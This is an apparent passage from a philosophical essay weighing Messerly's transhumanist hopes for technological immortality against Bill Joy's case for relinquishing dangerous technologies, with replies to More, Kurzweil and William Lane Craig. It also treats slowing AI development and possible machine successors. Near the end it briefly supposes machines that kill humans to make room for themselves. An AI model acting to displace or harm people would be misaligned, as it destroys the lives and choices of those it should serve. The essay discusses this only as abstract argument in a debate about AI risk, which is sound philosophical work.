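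Messerly's attack on the sanctity of human nature is more effective. Joy says his grandmother, a nurse who strongly respected the order of life, would probably have found it arrogant to design a "replacement species". Messerly thinks the arrogance lies in rating human nature so highly, and he adds that being human doesn't guarantee being humane. This is a fair challenge to Joy's claim that a robotic existence would mean the loss of our humanity, because Joy doesn't say which human qualities would disappear or why they couldn't survive in another form.

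But the same argument makes Joy's fear of small groups more reasonable. To show how bad human nature is, Messerly quotes Hegel's description of history as a "slaughter-bench". If people are like that, it seems unwise to put the means of mass destruction within reach of more of them. Messerly might reply that technology will also improve human nature. But that would have to happen before the worst people got these weapons, and he gives no reason to expect that it will.

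Finally, Messerly suggests that many opponents of immortality have something to lose, such as churches whose business depends on promising an afterlife. Whether or not this is fair to churches, it doesn't fit Joy, who was arguing against his own interests. He was chief scientist at a computer company when he wrote his essay, and he said he would be morally obliged to stop his own work if he came to think it made the world more dangerous.

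Messerly calls Joy a pessimist, and Pethokoukis, in *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later*, similarly treats Joy's essay as a turn towards pessimism about technology. Joy was gloomy about where things were heading, but he ended by saying that people's capacity for caring left him optimistic that they would confront the danger. Messerly is more pessimistic than Joy on this point, because he doubts that anyone can change course.

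### Whether relinquishment is impossible or wrong

More (2000) argues in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* that relinquishment can't work and would be wrong even if it could. He calls the policy "unworkable" and "ethically appalling", and adds that in practice it would bring authoritarian control and still fail.

Messerly also makes both objections, though less directly. In the Salon essay he writes that the future "will come regardless", which implies that relinquishment can't work. He also complains that accepting death now "impedes progress in eradicating death", which implies that holding back is wrong. The second claim is in tension with the first, because if people's attitudes can slow the research, a society that wanted to slow it could do so. He also asks whether societies should fund research to defeat death, a pointless question if the answer made no difference.

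Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, likewise treats the technologies as inevitable. The usual argument is that if one country or company holds back, a rival will go ahead. A chapter in *Medical Enhancement and Posthumanity* (2008) points out that this shows only that restraint is difficult, not that it is impossible or undesirable. It also notes that Kurzweil later wrote a joint editorial with Joy, and infers that he must have realised the argument proves too much. If rivalry made all restraint futile, restricting access to even the most dangerous techniques would be pointless.

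Verification is a harder problem for Joy. He wants inspections on an unprecedented scale, online and at physical sites, along with new protections for companies' trade secrets. Scientists would take something like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it. He admits that people will resist the loss of privacy and freedom. But if his second premise is right, and small groups can do terrible things with knowledge alone, inspectors would have to watch a great many people and would still miss some, which makes his remedy less convincing.

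His best answer is that relinquishment doesn't have to catch everyone. Small groups mostly use knowledge that large laboratories have already produced. If those laboratories stopped producing the most dangerous kinds, a terrorist would have to make the discovery alone, which is much harder than copying it. This would give us more time, perhaps a lot more, and inspectors could concentrate on a manageable number of companies and universities. Relinquishment wouldn't help with knowledge that is already public, as Joy recognises when he says that ideas can't be put back in a box.

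Brown and Duguid think Joy has overlooked the controls that society already places on technology. They recall the 1950s, when enthusiasts predicted a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists predicted nuclear apocalypse. Joy's own essay contains some evidence for their view. He reports that the public was uneasy about genetically modified food and seemed to be rejecting the idea that companies should be allowed to sell it unlabelled, a reaction that didn't require anyone to relinquish genetic engineering.

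Joy could reply that these controls usually start only after people see a harm, complain about it and get the rules changed, which is fine for food labels but too slow for something that copies itself. He warns that doing the right thing "only at last" may mean losing the chance to do it at all. He could also say that warnings like his are one way society controls technology. In a longer chapter in *The Invisible Future*, Brown and Duguid themselves observe that Albert Einstein called for government watchfulness over nuclear technology in 1939, that Oppenheimer warned of its dangers after the war, and that neither was a Luddite. On this view, relinquishment is an unusually strict social control, and the disagreement is about how strict the controls must be and how early they must start.

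The argument that relinquishment is wrong depends on what people would lose by it. Joy acknowledges the losses. He expects genetic engineering to treat or cure most diseases, and he repeats Drexler's hopes for cheap solar power and cures for cancer. Messerly would add the deaths of 150,000 people every day, or about 55 million a year. If technology could prevent all those deaths, every year of delay would be a catastrophe.

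But extinction would be a catastrophe too. About seven billion people were alive when Messerly wrote, so lowering the risk of extinction by ten percentage points would save 700 million of them on average, as many as die in nearly thirteen years. Even on Messerly's figures, and counting only people already alive, a ten-year delay would be worth it if it reduced the risk by that much. A one-point reduction would justify a delay of about fifteen months.

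This calculation assumes that progress would abolish every death, including accidents and murders, which favours Messerly, and that delay reduces the risk at all, which favours Joy. If relinquishment doesn't work, it causes deaths without preventing any, and More would be right to find it appalling. The moral objection therefore depends heavily on the practical objection that relinquishment wouldn't work, at least for anyone who thinks Joy's risks are real.

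### Slowing down instead of stopping

Governments could also try to slow a technology down without giving it up. For example, a law could make AI companies wait 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, so that outside evaluators could test the stronger model first.

A 90-day wait is far weaker than relinquishment, because the company still builds the next model, whereas Joy wanted people never to develop some technologies. The wait would give evaluators time to find a problem, but it would come closer to Joy's proposal only if the government could then block the next model and kept doing so.

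If the leading companies supported such a law, critics might suspect them of using it to hold back smaller rivals. That would be a good reason to have someone else write the rules. But it wouldn't show that the law was bad, because a company might gain from a rule that also makes people safer. Messerly's remark about churches that profit from death has the same weakness.

AI is in one way easier to restrain than Joy expected GNR technologies to be. Training the most powerful models takes enormous data centres, which inspectors can find and small groups can't afford. This advantage disappears once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, because people can then copy it as freely as Joy feared. Rules on training would have to take effect before that point and cover developers in China as well as the United States. Otherwise the companies that waited would fall behind those that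 didn't. Joy thought an arms race over the new technologies was perhaps the greatest risk, because it would be so hard to end.

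## Messerly's own judgment between optimism and pessimism

Messerly hopes for much of what Kurzweil and Moravec predict, but he doesn't promise it. In his 2015 essay on cosmic evolution, he writes, as Joy could have, that we don't know whether science and technology will bring a utopia, a dystopia or our destruction.

Messerly is most confident that nearly everyone will take a treatment for ageing once one works. He is also sure that defeating death would be good, but he wavers on whether science can do it. In Salon he called life-extending technology virtually inevitable. Reasonable Faith's *Transhumanism and the Meaning of Life* (2015), a podcast in which the Christian philosopher William Lane Craig criticises him, quotes two of his other pieces. In one, Messerly writes that we "might" overcome death in the near future. In the other, an attack on Craig, he writes that science will "probably"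 give us immortality. He does not estimate how likely it is that everything will turn out well.

He also sounds less fatalistic in 2015 than in the Salon essay. He calls people the "protagonists of the cosmic evolutionary epic", which suggests that they can affect how it unfolds.

Messerly wrote all of this by the end of 2015, long before today's AI systems existed. His uncertainty was about technology in general and didn't depend on how anyone would build AI, so we can't infer from it whether recent progress would make him more hopeful or more afraid.

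### Why he wants death to be optional

Messerly's first premise is that a mortal life can be meaningful but not completely so, because death limits how much meaning it can contain. An online review of *The Meaning of Life* gives more of his reasons. Death can cut short the projects that make a life worthwhile, and people who realise at the end that they have lived badly have no time left to change.

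These are good reasons to want a longer life, but they don't show that anyone needs an infinite one. Someone with a thousand years could finish many projects and start over several times. If complete meaning requires an infinite amount of meaning, even an immortal person would never have it, because on every birthday they would have lived only a finite number of years.

Some philosophers think that death gives life meaning. Trisel (2015), in *Does Death Give Meaning to Life?*, finds too little support for the claim that a life must end to be meaningful, which helps Messerly. But Trisel also concludes that finitude enhances or upholds the meaning in some people's lives. Messerly would let those people die if they wanted to, but that may not give them what they need, since a death they can always postpone hardly works as a deadline. Messerly also goes beyond defending free choice when he says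 that the loss of complete meaning is reason enough to desire immortality for "all conscious beings".

Messerly cites Beethoven's last quartets and the late works of Sophocles, Bertrand Russell and George Bernard Shaw to show what people gain from time. Beethoven's quartets are good evidence that people mature with age, but he died at 56, so they are poor evidence that a life of eighty years is too short. Messerly then imagines people like Einstein enriching the world for centuries, but the same treatment would also have kept people like Stalin alive.

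Messerly does better against the objection that death is natural. He replies that natural things can be bad, and that the desire for immortality is natural too. He adds that for most of history it was natural to die before 30. Here he confuses the average lifespan with the typical adult lifespan, though his argument doesn't need the figure. The average was so low largely because so many children died.

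His second premise is that complete meaning requires a life of infinitely good quality as well as an endless one. He thinks technology might supply this too, and asks why science couldn't infinitely enlarge consciousness if it can overcome death. But the two problems have little in common. To stop ageing, doctors would have to keep a body in the condition of a healthy thirty-year-old, which we know is possible because healthy thirty-year-olds exist, whereas we have no example of an infinite mind.

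Messerly says the risk is worth taking because no course is safe, but his premises allow a stronger argument. Without new technology, everyone alive will die and lose the chance of complete meaning, so by gambling on it they risk only what they would lose anyway. This is a reasonable argument for a dying person considering an experimental treatment.

The argument is a bad one for humanity as a whole, at least for someone with Messerly's views. In the 2015 essay, Messerly says that life is fully meaningful from an eternal perspective only if people succeed in making it better and more meaningful. Extinction would therefore deprive future people of their lives and also end any chance that the lives already lived could prove ultimately meaningful. Anyone who believes this should be unusually careful about the dangers that worried Joy.

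### Doubts about cosmic evolution

Messerly wrote the 2015 essay partly in response to readers of his earlier paper on the subject. One European philosopher agreed with him that the rational strategy is to move between hope and scepticism. But the philosopher thought most people should leave the scepticism to scholars, and would be happier believing in a grand cosmic vision like that of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit palaeontologist who thought evolution was heading towards union with God. An English psychologist said reading the paper was almost a religious experience, and found it more optimistic than sceptical.

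Messerly quotes both men and remains sceptical. He accepts that the universe has produced consciousness, beauty and meaning, and that these could increase exponentially, but he denies that they must.

Stewart (2026), in *The meaning of life in a universe whose ultimate origins are unknown*, is more confident that evolution has a direction. He argues that living things become better at evolving and cooperate more closely as evolution proceeds. Natural selection has mostly driven this blindly, but Stewart thinks people can learn where evolution is heading and guide themselves there, avoiding the destructive selection that would otherwise push them in that direction.

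Messerly could accept this trend and keep his doubts. Closer cooperation doesn't always make life more meaningful. Soldiers in a badly run army, for example, may cooperate closely without finding their lives more meaningful. A trend in evolution as a whole also doesn't protect any particular species, and destructive selection could eliminate ours.

### Hoping without expecting

Messerly nevertheless hopes that our descendants will live more meaningful lives than we do and that technology will save us. This is consistent with his doubt, because on a standard philosophical account, to hope for something is to want it while thinking it neither impossible nor certain.

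Andrew Chignell, who writes about hope in Kant, likewise distinguishes hope from optimism, and observes that most writers on environmental problems choose "hopeful pessimism". In *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*, Verdoux (2009) argues that people can have a moral duty to pursue enhancement technologies even if progress is an illusion and humanity's prospects are poor. Messerly is less gloomy, but he too can support a technology without predicting that it will turn out well.

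A hope can be consistent but unreasonable. Imagine two prisoners who both want to escape and think their chances are one in a thousand. One gives up because the chance is so small, and the other carries on because there is a chance. We can't use the standard account to determine which of them is sensible.

Messerly defends his hopes mainly by saying that they are useful, because they help people face the struggle of life and keep alive the possibility of creating something better. Blöser and Stahl (2017), in *Fundamental Hope and Practical Identity*, argue that some hopes don't need this kind of defence. They say people have reason to hold these hopes because they help keep their practical identity intact, roughly their sense of who they are and what they live for. Messerly's hope for the future seems to be a good example of such a hope, since he thinks working towards that future is the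 purpose of life.

Neither defence makes the future more likely to go well. This is harmless when hope encourages people to care for the planet or become better friends and parents, which Messerly says people's purpose requires. It matters much more when someone uses hope to justify a risk. A patient can reasonably hope that a dangerous operation will succeed but should still ask the surgeon for the odds before agreeing to it, and Messerly has no such odds for the future.

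### Craig's objections

Craig agrees with Messerly that death deprives our choices of ultimate significance, and that a fully meaningful life needs both immortality and infinite goodness. But he thinks that God provides both and that technology can provide neither.

Messerly had already answered the first half of this in the post that Craig discusses. Being part of your parents' plan, or your country's, doesn't necessarily give your life meaning, so he asks why being part of a god's plan would. And if gods simply radiate meaning, he asks how. In the Reasonable Faith podcast, Craig replies that Messerly has confused God with finite gods like Thor, and that God is goodness itself. This explains where infinite goodness might come from, but not how someone else's goodness makes my life meaningful.

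Craig calls Messerly's hope for technological immortality a "fairy story". His main objection is that physics rules it out. The sun will swell and burn the Earth. People might escape to other planets, but eventually every star will go out, leaving the universe with no usable energy for bodies or machines.

Messerly published his 2015 essay about five months after the podcast. Heat death comes up in it only when the European philosopher says that preaching it does people no good. That isn't a rebuttal, but Messerly's premises allow a better one. In the essay he hopes that life will culminate in complete meaning "or at least approach" it, so he could say that a billion good years would be well worth having even if the stars eventually went out. Most people would probably agree. But he would have to give up his infinite standard, because a billion years is no closer to infinity than eighty years.

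Craig also points out that a larger mind needn't be morally better. "You could have an evil infinite consciousness", he says. Messerly can reply that he wants people to overcome their moral limits as well as their physical ones, and that he expects the way forward to become clearer as people become more virtuous. But this reply describes the outcome he wants without giving any reason to think that people who use technology to become cleverer will also become kinder.

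Craig also complains that Messerly merely asserts that the purpose of life is to remove the constraints on our being. Craig is right that the passage he quotes gives no argument for this. But Messerly's premises do support the weaker claim that if knowledge, love and joy are good, people have reason to increase them. Increasing them is therefore a worthy purpose, though perhaps not the purpose of life.

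Finally, Messerly claims that religion rests mainly on a fear of death, and predicts that it will end when science defeats death. Craig answers that explaining why people hold a belief doesn't show that the belief is false. Craig is right, and his point also weakens Messerly's suggestion that opponents of immortality are protecting their psychological stability. The reviewer of *The Meaning of Life* makes the opposite suggestion, describing the wish for immortality as "good ol' dread of death" in a technologically advanced society. Both sides may well be afraid, but we still have to look at their arguments.

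### Two kinds of machine successor

Craig's evil mind raises a problem for anyone who is glad that the future doesn't need us, because whether it would be good for machines to replace people depends on what the machines are like.

Messerly's reasons apply well if our successors are conscious and carry on what people value. They would make discoveries, love one another and enjoy music, perhaps far better than we do. Messerly wants more knowledge, love, joy and beauty in the world, and his argument doesn't require the beings who have them to be biological. In the 2015 essay, he looks forward to post-human descendants who live fully meaningful lives.

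Messerly still has reason to object to some of the ways machines could become our successors. If they killed us to make room, they would take the chance of complete meaning from everyone who died, which is his complaint against death. They would also violate the freedom to choose that he defends in the Salon essay. His reasons support successors who live alongside people or follow them peacefully, or whom people choose to become.

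Suppose our successors are extremely capable but feel nothing. They run factories and prove theorems, but nobody enjoys the products or understands the proofs. Messerly says that meaning derives from consciousness and freedom, so by his account this world would contain no meaning. His mind children couldn't weep over our short lives in any sense that mattered. Kurzweil should be worried too, because in replying to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier in Edge's *One Half of an Argument*, he agrees that people shouldn't dismiss subjective experience as unimportant.

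Machines could also be conscious but spend eternity on something worthless, such as counting grains of sand. Messerly's reasons don't cover this case either. According to the reviewer of his book, he finds that most philosophers who believe in objective meaning locate it in engagement with "the good, the true, and the beautiful". The machines might enjoy counting, and Messerly does value pleasure, but this would be a sad end to cosmic evolution.

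So Messerly can welcome the first kind of successor but should dread the others. His optimism would be much better justified if developers could choose which kind to build.

To avoid building the sand-counters, developers would have to control their machines' goals, but doing so wouldn't show whether the machines feel anything. A company could build a machine that did everything people asked but had no inner life, and if Kurzweil is right that no scientific test can detect consciousness, the company might never know. Such a machine could be very useful, but by Messerly's standard it would not be a substitute for people.
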